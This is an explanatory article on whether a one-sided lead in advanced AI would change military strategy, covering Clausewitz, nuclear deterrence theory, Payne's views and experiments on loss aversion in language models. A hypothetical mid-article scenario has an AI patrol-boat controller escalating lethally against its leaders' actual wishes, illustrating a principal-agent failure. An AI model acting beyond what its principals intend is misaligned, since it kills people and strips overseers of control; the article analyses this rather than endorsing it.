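# How a One-Sided Lead in Advanced AI Would Change Military Strategy

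## What strategy, deterrence and a one-sided AI lead mean

Military strategy is the use of armed force, or the threat of it, to reach political goals. Since the mid-twentieth century, nuclear weapons have limited what the strongest states can hope to gain by attacking each other, because the attacker would risk its own destruction. Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) could give one state much better AI than its rivals. That state might find enemy forces sooner, break into networks more easily and design weapons that no other state could match. Some strategists and AI researchers expect such a lead to bring a usable and lasting advantage. Others expect that rivals would attack before the lead was fully developed, that nuclear weapons would reduce its value, or that victories in battle would bring no political result. An older dispute concerns whether war is by definition a contest between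 human wills, and so whether machines could change its nature. Most of the vocabulary for both debates comes from the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz and the nuclear strategists of the Cold War.

### War as violence for political ends

Carl von Clausewitz, who fought in the Napoleonic Wars, treated war as violence that a state uses to impose its will on an opponent for a political aim. That aim determines how much the state should be willing to sacrifice and when it should stop fighting. The German word he used, *Politik*, is broader than any English equivalent. It covers both policy (the ambitions of a particular state) and politics (the interaction of people on a large scale), as Military Strategy Magazine's *The Continuing Relevance of Clausewitz* explains. So each side has a purpose in a war, but neither controls the struggle that determines the war's course.

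Clausewitz saw three forces at work in every war and called them a trinity. Passion is the hatred that moves people to fight. Chance is luck and probability. Policy is the reasoning that subordinates the fighting to a goal. The relative strength of these forces differs between wars and can shift during one, as when heavy losses turn a limited dispute into a national cause.

Plans also go wrong in ways that no planner can list beforehand, which Clausewitz called friction. *On War* compares it to the last two stages of a day's journey by post-horse. The trip is easy on a main road until the traveller finds no fresh horses at the next station, then meets hills, bad roads and a dark night, and is glad to arrive anywhere at all. An army suffers more friction than a traveller because it consists of individuals, and the least important of them can cause a delay. Rain alone may turn a battalion's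 three-hour march into an eight-hour one.

Commanders also face uncertainty, which Clausewitz reckoned hides three-quarters of the things on which they have to base a decision. People now call this the "fog of war", though he never used the phrase, as The Bulwark's *The ‘Fog of War’ Is No Excuse* points out. He also observed that new reports can leave a commander less certain than before, because they arrive piecemeal and keep unsettling decisions already made. This matters for AI because more data need not reduce uncertainty. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, the political scientist Erica Lonergan (2025) contrasts the hope that AI will give commanders near-perfect awareness of the battlefield with the view of the analyst Edward Geist, who expects AI to increase uncertainty by making deception more effective.

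Military writers usually separate the nature of war from its character. In *Understanding War's Enduring Nature Alongside its Changing Character*, Mewett (2014) defines war's nature as what distinguishes it from other things, such as its violence and the interaction of opponents. Its character is how a given era fights, including weapons such as muskets, tanks and drones. American military leaders have adopted the distinction. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (2019) reported that their chairman, General Joseph Dunford, often said that the character of war had changed but its nature had not, and that the national military strategy built on this idea.

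Clausewitz called war "more than a true chameleon". *No Guarantees When It Comes to War*, published by the Association of the United States Army, interprets the phrase to mean that passion, chance and policy are always present in war, but their substance and their relations to one another vary. On that reading, AI could alter war deeply, through new weapons or faster decisions, without changing its nature. Anyone who claims that AI does change war's nature would have to show that one of the three elements disappears, or stops being human in a way that matters.

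### Deterrence and compellence

States get much of the benefit of armed force without using it. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the American economist and nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling distinguished taking something by brute force from coercing someone into handing it over. Coercion works only if the victim can foresee the harm and still avoid it by giving in.

Deterrence is coercion that aims to prevent an action. Deterrence by punishment threatens unacceptable harm in return. Throughout the Cold War, for example, the United States told the Soviet Union that it would answer a nuclear attack with nuclear retaliation. Deterrence by denial makes an attack unlikely to succeed. NATO kept large conventional forces in West Germany so that Soviet planners could not count on a quick conquest.

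Compellence is the use of threats to make an opponent do something or give something up. Schelling coined the word in *The Art of Commitment*. The standard Cold War example is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States blockaded Cuba and threatened stronger action to make the Soviet Union remove its missiles.

Schelling thought compellence was harder than deterrence, for reasons unrelated to the threatening side's strength. A state that wants to deter can prepare and then wait for its opponent to make the first move. To compel, it has to act first and set a deadline, because otherwise the opponent can put off complying indefinitely. It also has to make clear how much it wants. There was little doubt about what the Western garrison in West Berlin would resist, but if it had pushed into East Berlin, nobody could have known how far it expected the other side to retreat.

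Every threat also needs a promise. "One more step and I shoot" works only if the other person believes that stopping will keep him alive. With deterrence, each day that nothing happens is evidence that the promise is being kept. With compellence, the victim must trust that giving up one mile will not bring a demand for a second. A state whose power is growing may be unable to make that promise believable, because breaking it will become easier. Scholars of international relations call this a commitment problem, and it is a difficulty for any state that hopes to use a widening lead in AI to win concessions. Schelling also noted that an enemy who expects an attack whatever he does has more reason to strike, and to strike quickly.

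### Nuclear weapons and the idea that nobody can win

A state has a second-strike capability if its nuclear forces could survive an attack and inflict unacceptable damage in retaliation. From 1960 the United States had missile submarines on patrol that could fire even if a Soviet attack had destroyed every American bomber base. Counterforce means attacking an enemy's weapons, especially its nuclear weapons, rather than its cities. American plans for general war gave high priority to destroying Soviet missiles and bombers before they could be launched.

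Escalation is when a conflict grows more violent, whether or not anyone intends it. During the Cuban missile crisis, an American U-2 spy plane strayed over the Soviet Union because of a navigational error, and Soviet commanders might have read the flight as preparation for an attack. Escalation dominance is the ability to outmatch an opponent at each higher level of violence, so that escalating favours the side that has it. The United States sought something like it when it prepared to meet and block Soviet forces at any level, from a border clash to limited nuclear strikes.

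Crisis stability means that neither side in a crisis gains by striking first. The Berlin crisis of 1961 shows how easily it could fail. Warsaw Pact armies surrounded West Berlin, and NATO could not have held the city with conventional forces. The historian Francis Gavin, in *Book Review Roundtable*, describes a memorandum that President Kennedy read that July, in which Schelling proposed that any nuclear strike should signal resolve and shared risk rather than aim to win the battle. Gavin thinks Soviet leaders might have mistaken a limited strike for the start of a general one and fired their own weapons before losing them. Knowing this, an American president would have had reason to strike massively at the outset or not at all. An attack made because the enemy seems about to strike is called pre-emptive, while a preventive attack comes earlier, to stop a rival from growing stronger.

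Mutual assured destruction (MAD) is the condition in which two states each have a second-strike capability against the other. The political scientist Robert Jervis insisted that "MAD is a fact, not a policy", meaning that both societies were vulnerable whatever their leaders planned to do with their weapons. Charles Glaser, a contributor to Gavin's roundtable, explains why the condition was hard to escape. Each superpower deployed roughly 10,000 strategic warheads, and destroying between tens and a few hundred targets would have been enough to bring down the other's society. A first strike that destroyed 98 percent of such a force would still leave about 200 warheads.

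Jervis drew from this the central claim of his theory of the nuclear revolution, that secure arsenals on both sides make military victory between nuclear powers impossible. He counts a state as victorious if it ends a war better off than it began or, by a less demanding test, better off than if it had made the concessions that would have avoided the fighting. Jervis observes in *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons* that Britain and France failed the first test in the Second World War but passed the second, since defeat by the Nazis would have been worse. Neither side in an all-out nuclear war would pass either test. Such a war could also be over in days or hours, leaving no chance to bargain once the damage became clear.

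If Jervis was right, political outcomes between such states should not depend much on who has more or better weapons, which calls the value of an AI lead into question. But he allowed that starting a war one does not expect to win can still be rational if the likely consequences of not fighting look even worse. A government that expected a rival to gain permanent dominance might reason this way.

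Governments have not always behaved as Jervis thought they should. Nina Tannenwald, another contributor to the roundtable, lists the American pursuit of missile defence and nuclear superiority, including the decision in 2002 to abandon the treaty that limited missile defences. Jervis's answer was that leaders went on applying ideas from before the nuclear age. This may well be true, but if so, the theory is a poor guide to what leaders would do with a new technology that seemed to offer a way out of vulnerability. In the theory's favour, the superpowers never fought each other directly, and no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

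A more technical criticism is that nuclear arsenals may not be secure against attack. Albert Wohlstetter argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958) that deterrence does not follow automatically when both sides have nuclear weapons, and that its requirements are stringent. Historical work by Brendan Green and Austin Long has since shown that the United States could use its intelligence to threaten Soviet nuclear forces more effectively than scholars had known. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press add that new technology is making counterforce attacks easier, though they accept that wealthy states can keep their forces survivable at considerable cost and effort. This work does not refute Jervis's reasoning about two states that both have secure forces, but it suggests that states have to keep working to make their forces secure, and AI may change how hard that is.

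### What a lead in AI could mean

A unilateral capability advantage is one state's lead in AI, and in the weapons or methods derived from it, that its rivals cannot yet match. Such leads can differ greatly in size, and writers who disagree about the consequences sometimes have different sizes in mind.

The smallest lead is one in military tools. AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a bomb, and Lonergan groups its current and near-term military uses into intelligence analysis, decision support, integration into weapons such as drones, and cyber operations. A state could be ahead in all of these while its rivals had similar underlying AI but used it less well. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that militaries gain an advantage from a technology more often by fitting it into their training, doctrine and routines than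 by inventing it. It expects military AI to remain in flux for years because armed forces absorb new technology slowly.

A larger lead would come from being first to have artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. The holder could use it for weapons design, code-breaking, logistics and further AI research at the same time, so an advantage in one field might lead to advantages in the others. AGI might also help an army adapt to new tools faster, although factories, budgets and commanders would still limit the pace.

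The largest lead would be sole possession of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some writers expect this to give its holder a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. The holder would still need some means of using the AI against rivals, such as cyberattacks, robots or new weapons. Experience with targeting software or drones is rather weak evidence about this kind of lead, though it is fairly good evidence about the smallest kind.

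In late 2026, the most capable AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, often complete technical work that would take a skilled engineer a day or longer. Nuclear forces have also become less regulated since New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 with no successor. China is expanding its arsenal and tested a missile over the Pacific in July. Whether its arsenal could survive a first strike is disputed. Perry World House now counts three great-power nuclear "peers", whereas Jervis built his theory on two. It doubts that the Cold War model of arms control can be adapted to three.

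Views on a one-sided lead fall into four broad positions. The strategist Kenneth Payne and others hold that AI changes the nature of war, because machines would make choices that humans have always made. Others side with Clausewitz and reply that war stays political and that AI mainly changes who wins. They include Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay, who doubt that AI can replace human judgment in the fog of war. A third camp, thinking chiefly of AGI and superintelligence, expects a large enough lead to be decisive, because its holder could disarm or intimidate every rival before they caught up. The AI-safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, think the danger is greatest before any such lead is secure, when rivals still have time to attack. They propose that states deter bids for dominance by threatening to sabotage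 the AI projects involved.

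## The view that AI changes what war is

Kenneth Payne, a political psychologist at King's College London, has made the fullest case that AI changes the nature of war. He expects war to remain violent, emotional and subject to chance, but he thinks the kind of mind that makes the decisions will change. Earlier inventions changed what people could do to each other, but people still chose when to attack, how much to risk and when to stop. In *Strategy, Evolution, and War* (2018), Payne argues that AI will take over some of those choices and make them in ways no human would. He also argues that a society that sends machines to fight instead of soldiers has less reason to restrain its government.

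### Strategy as the work of human minds

Payne defines strategy as the purposeful use of violence for political ends. This definition includes chimpanzees, which attack other chimpanzees to keep access to resources and mates. He thinks war was a constant threat to early humans and helped shape the human mind. The main ways for a group to win were to bring more fighters than its enemy or to use surprise and deception. Holding a large group together takes a brain that can keep track of many relationships, and deception takes theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else believes and intends.

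Those minds have habits that affect strategy. The analyst T. Greer, in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing The Psychology of Strategy & Strategy, Evolution, and War*, lists those Payne emphasises. People overrate their chances in risky ventures and their control over events. They blame a rival's behaviour on its character when its circumstances would explain it better. Anger makes them more certain. They also want esteem for themselves and their groups. In an earlier book on Vietnam, Payne cites a memo in which an American official attributed 70 percent of the reason for escalating to avoiding humiliation, and the other 30 percent to keeping South Vietnam out of Chinese hands and helping its people.

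In *Artificial Intelligence*, an article in the journal *Survival*, Payne (2018) counts only two revolutions in strategy. The first came about 100,000 years ago, when humans developed language, empathy and complex tools. The second is beginning now, as AI, which has no body or upbringing, starts to shape decisions. Payne excludes gunpowder, steam and tanks because they did not change the psychology of strategy.

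### Why Payne ranks AI above the atomic bomb

More surprisingly, nuclear weapons are not on the list either. Payne disagrees with the American strategist Bernard Brodie, who reportedly said on hearing of the atomic bomb that everything he had written was obsolete. Payne accepts Jervis's point that nuclear weapons made punishment far more powerful. But states had threatened punishment before 1945, and they continued to practise denial afterwards by hardening and hiding their forces. Leaders still had to judge what an opponent wanted and how much risk it would accept.

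In the 1950s and 1960s some American theorists tried to make those judgments more scientific. They used game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, to work out how a government might apply force in calculated amounts. Payne doubts that this had much to do with how leaders behaved in the crises over Berlin and Cuba. In the recordings from October 1962, Kennedy's advisers are confused and afraid, and they work out what to do as they go. In an interview with the Carnegie Council about his book *I, Warbot* (2021), Payne describes Kennedy telling his aides to consider what Khrushchev was thinking. When General Curtis LeMay urged an invasion of Cuba, Kennedy asked how Khrushchev would respond. LeMay said Khrushchev would do nothing, an answer that more or less ended LeMay's influence on the discussion.

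Game theory could not remove emotion from strategy, because emotional people had to apply it. Payne thinks AI can, "and therein lies AI's true radicalism". He also notes that a strong taboo separates nuclear weapons from all others, so a government knows when it is about to cross the line. A comparable line is hard to draw for AI, because it is useful at every level of violence and in dull work such as logistics. He suggests that a marginal lead in AI could be decisive, whereas even a crude nuclear arsenal can deter a much stronger state.

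Whether AI is a bigger revolution in war than nuclear weapons depends on what counts as a revolution. If it means a change in who makes decisions, AI ranks higher almost by definition. But Jervis was asking what states can still hope to gain by fighting, and nuclear weapons have so far changed that much more than AI has.

### How a machine might decide differently

Some of the differences Payne expects would be improvements. A machine does not get tired, become attached to a favorite theory or give in to group pressure. But he thinks some human traits that look like defects also help people limit a war.

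One difference is that people often "satisfice", meaning they accept an option that is good enough and stop looking for the best one. Payne expects machines to keep optimising whatever measure they have. A government that wants a quiet border might accept a ceasefire that mostly holds, but a system instructed to minimise hostile incidents would have reason to keep pressing until there were none, even if the pressure did more harm than the incidents.

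People also change their aims during a war. Payne observes that humans "often don't know what they want" until the fighting has started. A government may go to war over a province and, after heavy losses, decide that it must overthrow the enemy's regime, or that the province was never worth it. A machine needs some statement of the goal beforehand. Payne asks whether it should then serve what its leaders wanted at the outset, what they want now, or what it predicts they will want later. Each answer could produce a different list of targets.

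Social scientists call this difficulty a principal-agent problem. One party (the principal) delegates a task to another (the agent) and cannot be sure that the agent will do what it wanted. Armies have always faced this problem, and they cope partly through empathy, since a general who leaves a decision to a local commander can imagine how that officer will react. Payne told the Carnegie Council that with AI the problem is "on steroids". The machine reasons in unfamiliar ways and may act too quickly for anyone to correct it. Its instructions may also contain assumptions that their writers never noticed.

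He gives the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go, partly through a move that made expert spectators gasp. An unexpected move is welcome in Go because everyone agrees on what winning means, while in war the people in charge may still be arguing about it.

### The defender's advantage and the limits on escalation

Payne draws two military consequences from this psychology. The first concerns Clausewitz's claim that defence is stronger than attack, which Payne connects to prospect theory. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who developed the theory, found that people take more risks to avoid a loss than to secure a gain. If two armies fight over a valley that one of them holds, the defenders will endure a great deal to keep what they have, while the attackers, who would be gaining something new, are more likely to give up when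 the fighting gets hard.

A machine that assigned the valley the same value whoever held it would have no such bias. If both sides relied on such machines, the defender's extra determination would disappear. If only the attacker did, the defenders would be just as determined as before, but the attacker would no longer be the first to give up. Payne adds that AI would let the attacker exploit its initiative faster, so he expects AI to favour offence.

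This conclusion is less certain than the psychology behind it. Clausewitz also credited the defender with practical advantages, such as terrain and the benefit of waiting, and a change in how the attacker thinks does not remove them. A government could also instruct its AI to value its own territory more highly than anyone else's.

The second consequence concerns escalation. Clausewitz at first thought that passion would drive war to an extreme, but he later observed that real wars stay limited because the belligerents have limited means and particular aims. Those aims limit a war only if someone keeps judging whether they justify the fighting. Payne fears that an AI that misread its principals' wishes would fail to do this, and he gives the example of a system that escalates to meet fixed criteria for credibility.

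He does not work through an example, but suppose a state puts an AI in charge of uncrewed patrol boats in disputed waters. Its leaders have a reputation for weakness, so they order the system to protect the country's credibility. They define this as answering any hostile act within ten minutes, at the same level of force or one level higher. A rival warship then rams and sinks one of the boats.

The leaders would rather let the incident pass. Nobody has died, trade talks open in three days, and their intelligence suggests that the captain acted without orders. None of this appears in the system's instructions, so it fires on the warship and kills some of the crew. The rival shells a naval base in return, and the system retaliates again. By the time the leaders step in, some of their own sailors are dead and the public wants revenge, so backing down is much harder than it would have been at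 the start.

Nothing in this story malfunctions, but a human commander with the same orders might well have telephoned headquarters, or guessed that the orders were not meant for a case like this. The leaders could require the system to ask permission, but they would lose the speed that led them to automate. In *Warbots*, a review of Payne's *I, Warbot*, Salisbury (2021) reports that Payne wants such machines to understand a commander's intentions and work creatively to achieve them. Payne acknowledges a tension here between creativity and efficiency. A machine might also make the opposite error and ignore an insult that its country was not prepared to forgive, because it has no sense of wounded prestige.

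### How much of war machines would decide

In *I, Warbot*, Payne is more cautious about how far machines will rise in the chain of command. He expects them to take many tactical decisions, such as how an aircraft manoeuvres in combat, and thinks they might take operational ones, such as when to commit reserves across a theatre of war. He expects strategy itself to stay with humans for the rest of his lifetime, because it involves questions about what people want and how hard they will fight for it. He argues that there would have to be a "firebreak" somewhere in between, where humans take over, but he cannot say where.

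Hoffman (2023), in *Four Battlegrounds and I, Warbot*, quotes Payne's prediction that warbots will be "incredible combatants, but limited strategists". Payne based it on a distinction between searching through known possibilities, which machines did well, and imagining a problem differently, which he thought they could not do. This reasonably described programs that had each mastered a single game, but it fits the general-purpose language models of 2026 much less well.

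Hoffman also reads Payne as agreeing with the orthodox view that war's nature is unlikely to change, since Payne writes that war will remain "done by and to humans". This seems to conflict with the publisher's claim that *Strategy, Evolution, and War* shows AI transforming the nature of war. Payne's answer, in the Carnegie Council interview, is that the nature of war has more than one aspect, and that decision-making will change while violence, emotion and chance stay as they are.

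Payne's stronger thesis therefore depends on AI reaching the decisions that matter most. Major Aaron Cross, reviewing the 2018 book for Air University Press, notes that Payne separates tactical AI, which still follows human strategic logic, from artificial general intelligence, which would reach its conclusions in a way foreign to humans. But the separation between tactical AI and strategic decisions may be less firm than it sounds. Payne points out that an F-35 pilot pulls the trigger after on-board software has selected and combined the information about the target. A head of government who relied on AI for intelligence and options would similarly keep formal control over a choice that the software had already narrowed.

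Payne suggests combining human and machine minds as a safeguard, so that human motives stay in the process. Salisbury finds that his thought experiment about such a team raises more questions than it answers. The humans might trust the machine too much or ignore it, and an adversary might not know which of them it was dealing with.

### When one side risks only machines

The political half of the case requires only machines that can fight in place of soldiers, not AI that thinks strangely. Immanuel Kant argued in 1795 that citizens whose consent is required for a war will hesitate, because they will bear its hardships. In Clausewitz's terms, public passion and the loss of life both act on policy. If a government can fight without casualties on its own side, that pressure weakens.

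In the 2018 article, Payne expects the effect to be largest in states that dislike casualties, which are also the most likely to have advanced military AI. These states would become more willing to accept wars that they would once have avoided. He thinks the net result is unclear, because the same states might also deter small aggressions that they used to tolerate. Allies without such systems would still be risking lives, so they might offer political support but stay out of the fighting, and become something like client states. In the Carnegie Council interview, he adds that a smaller, more automated force would draw fewer civilians into service, which could unbalance the relationship between army, government and society that Clausewitz described.

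Drones have already provided a partial test. The Pew Research Center found in 2015 that 58 percent of Americans approved of drone strikes against extremists in countries such as Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, after more than a decade of such strikes. This does not show that drones caused the approval, since respondents may have supported attacking those targets by any means. In *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018), James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke used survey experiments to isolate the effect, and concluded that drones influence Americans' support for military action in important but not uniform ways.

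Low risk to soldiers can also give a president a legal argument for not asking Congress to authorise a military campaign. American law requires a president to end hostilities after 60 days unless Congress authorises them. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that its air campaign in Libya did not amount to "hostilities", partly because American forces faced so little danger.

In *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002), the legal scholar Paul Kahn saw a moral problem in this kind of fighting. He argued that soldiers are morally permitted to kill each other because each threatens the other. A side that runs no risk loses that justification, and its use of force starts to look like policing, which has to be aimed at the guilty. Kahn also thought that an enemy unable to reach the soldiers would look for other people to hurt, including civilians. If he is right, casualties would shift to those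 people, which may revive public passion.

The drone evidence applies only partly to a one-sided lead in AI, because the targets in Pakistan and Yemen could do little to the United States at home. A nuclear-armed rival could do great damage there, so a war against it would still be risky even if robots replaced soldiers. Machines may still make the early stages of a confrontation calmer. Payne suspects that a robot disabling another robot would provoke less anger than an attack that killed a crew, though nobody has much experience of this. When China seized an American underwater drone, for example, it soon gave the drone back.

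Even a large political effect might not change war's nature, because Clausewitz expected the balance within his trinity to vary. A war that the attacker's public barely notices, even though the defenders do, could be an extreme case of that variation.

### Objections from prehistory and from language models

Reviewers have mostly attacked the evolutionary story. Greer points out that archaeological evidence of war is hard to find from the Pleistocene, the period when humans evolved, and becomes plentiful only later. By some estimates, 10 to 15 percent of foraging societies had no experience of war when anthropologists first met them. An evolutionary account also has to explain why people would die for comrades who share few of their genes, when they could let others take the risk. Greer thinks Payne mostly passes over these problems and offers no testable model. Shaffer (2019) calls the book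 "highly speculative", though he notes that Payne says so himself.

Greer and Cross both add that the evidence is too Western. Payne's historical cases are ancient Greece, Napoleonic Europe and the Cold War, and most of the psychological research comes from Western samples. Optimism bias, for example, may not take the same form in East Asia.

Payne's argument can hold even if much of this is right. As Greer says, human psychology is behind every decision about war, whether evolution or culture produced it, and the argument requires only that machines think differently from people. But if culture produced many of these habits, people may pass them on through language. The most capable AI systems learn from human writing, so they could pick up human biases from it.

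In the 2018 article, Payne wrote that AI is not susceptible to loss aversion. He later tested this in *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), giving five language models a series of invented dilemmas, each with three options. One option guaranteed half a point of whatever was at stake, such as territory. The others offered a 50 percent chance of one point or a 25 percent chance of two. All three were worth the same on average. He described each dilemma both as a threatened loss and as a possible gain, and asked each model 25 times.

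| Dilemma | Chose the safe option when facing a loss | Chose the safe option when facing a gain |
|---|---|---|
| Maritime crisis | 24% | 55% |
| Border dispute | 25% | 68% |
| Border dispute, in French | 25% | 40% |
| Trade route | 88% | 82% |
| Championship game | 8% | 89% |
| Business merger | 66% | 62% |
| Career change | 87% | 42% |

In the maritime and border crises, the models gambled more when they were losing, as people do. But they chose the most aggressive option only once in the three English-language international crises. The bias toward gambling when losing reversed in the career dilemma and almost vanished in the merger. When Payne gave two of the models the same choices in mathematical notation, they nearly always answered that the options were equal, so he concluded that the bias lies in the language.

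Other experiments suggest that the effect also depends on the model. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models with 360 people on simple gambles. Models trained for mathematical reasoning behaved almost like ideal calculators, and their choices changed little when the question mentioned losses instead of gains. Conversational models were easily swayed by the wording, more so than the human participants. Payne had found no consistent difference of this kind. In his experiments, the reasoning model o3 usually worked out that the military options were equal and still took more risk when losing. The most likely explanation is that Ge and colleagues used bare sums of money, while Payne told stories about sovereignty and national standing.

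More information sometimes reduces the effect of wording on a model's choices. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) asked six models, answering directly, to choose between a safe and a risky response to disasters and financial losses. With no further details, the models chose the safe response between 27 and 79 percentage points less often when the wording stressed losses. When the models could read up to four cards about the options, the gap shrank from 62 points to 4 for GPT-4.1 but grew slightly for GPT-4o-mini. Most of the cards also counted against the risky option, so some of the improvement may have come from their content rather than from reduced sensitivity to wording.

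Payne's 2018 claim that AI is free of loss aversion is therefore wrong for many language models, at least on problems described in words. This weakens his case that AI favours the attacker. It weakens the principal-agent argument less, because that argument doesn't depend on machines being free of bias. A system that takes more risks because a briefing calls a province "lost" would be hard for its own government to predict, and a rival might learn to exploit it.

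A model that makes choices similar to a person's may have different reasons for caution. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) leaves open whether models lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev or have absorbed some of its effects from human writing.

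## The view that war stays political and AI mainly changes who wins

Someone can accept most of what Payne says about how machines choose and still deny that AI changes the nature of war. On this view, a war needs one side that wants a political result and another that can refuse to grant it. Better AI may help a government destroy an enemy army faster and with fewer casualties, but it cannot settle what the war is for or make the losers accept the terms.

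AI could still matter a great deal on this view, because better weapons often decide who wins. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), Jon Lindsay mentions Omdurman, where a British-led army with machine guns routed a larger Sudanese force in 1898. He thinks such mismatches are rare, since armies have strong reasons to adapt before they suffer one. On this view, then, a one-sided lead in AI would bring real but temporary advantages, and people would still have to use them to get what a government wants.

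### Cheap prediction and scarce judgment

The best-known version of the argument is *Prediction and Judgment*, an article by Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) in the journal *International Security*. It treats AI as a technology that makes prediction easy, where prediction means filling in missing information, such as tomorrow's weather or the type of vehicle in a blurred photograph. A decision also needs data, action and judgment, and judgment means working out how much each possible outcome is worth. In Lindsay's example, a forecast gives the chance of rain, but whether to carry an umbrella also depends on how much someone minds getting wet.

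When bread gets cheaper, people buy more butter to go with it. Similarly, as AI makes prediction easier, armies will make many more predictions and need more people to decide which are worth acting on. Goldfarb and Lindsay's earlier essay, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), cites digital networks as a precedent. The networks automated much of the collection of battlefield data, and headquarters grew because people had to interpret it all.

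The essay sorts military tasks by how much data exists and how easily people can specify what they want:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Goals easy to specify** | Machines can take over (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| **Goals hard to specify** | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People do better (strategy, command) |

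An army restocking a depot knows what it wants and has years of records. The goal is also clear when a drone hunts missile launchers, but if the drone has few images to learn from, it may hit a fuel truck instead. A government choosing war aims has neither agreed goals nor many comparable cases.

Whether commanders can write down their judgment in advance affects who holds authority. If they can, one decision by a senior commander can govern thousands of machine actions. If they cannot, junior soldiers must judge more for themselves, including whether the data behind a prediction are reliable and whether acting on it makes political sense.

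An enemy that understands this will attack the data and the judgment. It can feed false information to sensors, use tactics that the AI never met in training, position its forces so that hitting them causes a scandal, or try to split the coalition that has to agree on the goals. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect wars with AI to be long and inconclusive more often than quick. They infer this from incentives, not from wars fought with AI, and they assume that the weaker side has time to find the AI's blind spots, which it might not have if the other side's lead is large enough to end the war in days.

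On the other hand, a sudden blow has to work the first time. Lindsay recalls the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan for an automated shield against ballistic missiles. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from one of its advisory panels because he thought nobody could make the software trustworthy. The system's designers would have to make assumptions about enemy missiles and decoys, which the enemy could change when it attacked, and they could not test the system under realistic conditions. Programmers had repaired military software in the field during the Vietnam War, but a missile battle would be over in 30 to 90 minutes. AI that writes and checks code well removes some of these difficulties, but it cannot reveal a decoy the enemy has never shown.

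### Whether command needs a kind of reasoning that machines lack

Hunter and Bowen (2023) argue in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* that command decisions depend on abductive logic, that machine learning depends on inductive logic, and that no amount of data or computing power can turn inductive logic into abductive logic.

Induction generalises from known cases, while abduction guesses at an explanation. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026) traces abduction to the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who described it as reasoning from a surprising fact to a hypothesis that would make the fact unsurprising. Suppose an enemy division's radios go silent. A system generalising from 40 such silences, 30 of them followed by an attack, will put the chance of an attack at 75 percent. A commander might notice that the silence began the day after his own side acted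 on an intercepted message, and suspect that the enemy now knows its codes are broken. If that had never happened before, the record of past silences would not contain the explanation.

An AI program that beat a human F-16 pilot in a simulated dogfight in 2020 showed signs of this kind of brittleness. Hunter and Bowen endorse Goldfarb and Lindsay's doubts about that result, because the program had adapted so closely to complex threats that a simpler one fooled it.

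They consider undecidability the biggest obstacle. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case, and they cite work showing that undecidability arises even in the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. This is a weak reason for preferring human generals, since nobody has shown that people can solve undecidable problems either. Commanders rely on guesses that are good enough, and a machine could do the same.

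### Which premises the agents of 2026 undercut

These arguments described the AI of their time. Hunter and Bowen were writing about narrow machine learning and said that general AI existed only in science fiction. Lindsay said much the same in 2023. He also examined eight conditions that favour automation and found that war rarely meets them. Two of these were that the task requires no common sense and that nobody needs the decision explained. Language-model agents have weakened the objections based on these two conditions, because they apply broad background knowledge to unfamiliar problems and can give reasons for what they recommend, although those reasons may not match how they reached the answer. Lindsay's other objections have held up better. Wars are still rare and unlike one another, and they change as they go on, which makes them difficult for any system that learns from examples.

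Machine learning can now do abduction, which is reasoning from a surprising observation to an explanation. The best agents do this in ordinary engineering work when they trace an unfamiliar software fault to its cause. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) attributes to language models only an "abductive appearance". That may be right about how they work, but a commander would care mainly about whether their guesses were correct.

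Reliability is a more serious problem. *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models. On one set of everyday situations, the models averaged 84.5 percent when choosing between explanations and 38.2 percent when producing their own. In another test, a model received evidence about a series of cyberattacks over four to six turns and named the hacking group it thought responsible after each turn. It gave the same name every time in 78.5 percent of 400 runs, and it moved from a wrong first answer to a right final one in only seven runs.

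An intelligence officer who clung to a first guess this way would be easy to deceive. But the experiment did not include the strongest models of 2026, and in the hacking test Salimi and colleagues turned the models' built-in reasoning off or down to a minimum. The experiment shows a weakness in cheaper models when they answer quickly, but does not establish a limit on AI.

Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument about judgment is harder to assess because the word covers two things. One is skill at working out what somebody would want. A model with data on a person's habits can infer that she hates getting wet and tell her to take an umbrella, so this part of judgment has become a prediction problem. The other is the authority to decide. If a cabinet is split over a ceasefire, a model may correctly predict every minister's vote, but the ministers still set the policy by voting. Better AI does not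 remove that authority, though ministers could choose to give it up.

### Organisation and doctrine in earlier military revolutions

Historical cases also give reason to doubt that a lead in AI would turn directly into a lead in war. A revolution in military affairs is a change in how armed forces fight and organise themselves that makes earlier methods obsolete. Soviet theorists developed a version of the idea in the 1980s, when they worried that American sensors and precision weapons would cancel the Soviet advantage in numbers. Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, adapted the idea, arguing that technology makes a revolution possible but that it happens only when forces develop new concepts of operation and, in many cases, new organisations.

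The Georgetown research centre CSET illustrates the point with aircraft carriers. Before the Second World War, the American and Japanese navies both had advanced carriers and aircraft. CSET credits the American advantage to new ways of organising and using them, with carriers replacing battleships at the centre of the fleet. Its other example is the German blitzkrieg, which separated tank units from infantry so that the tanks could move at their own speed.

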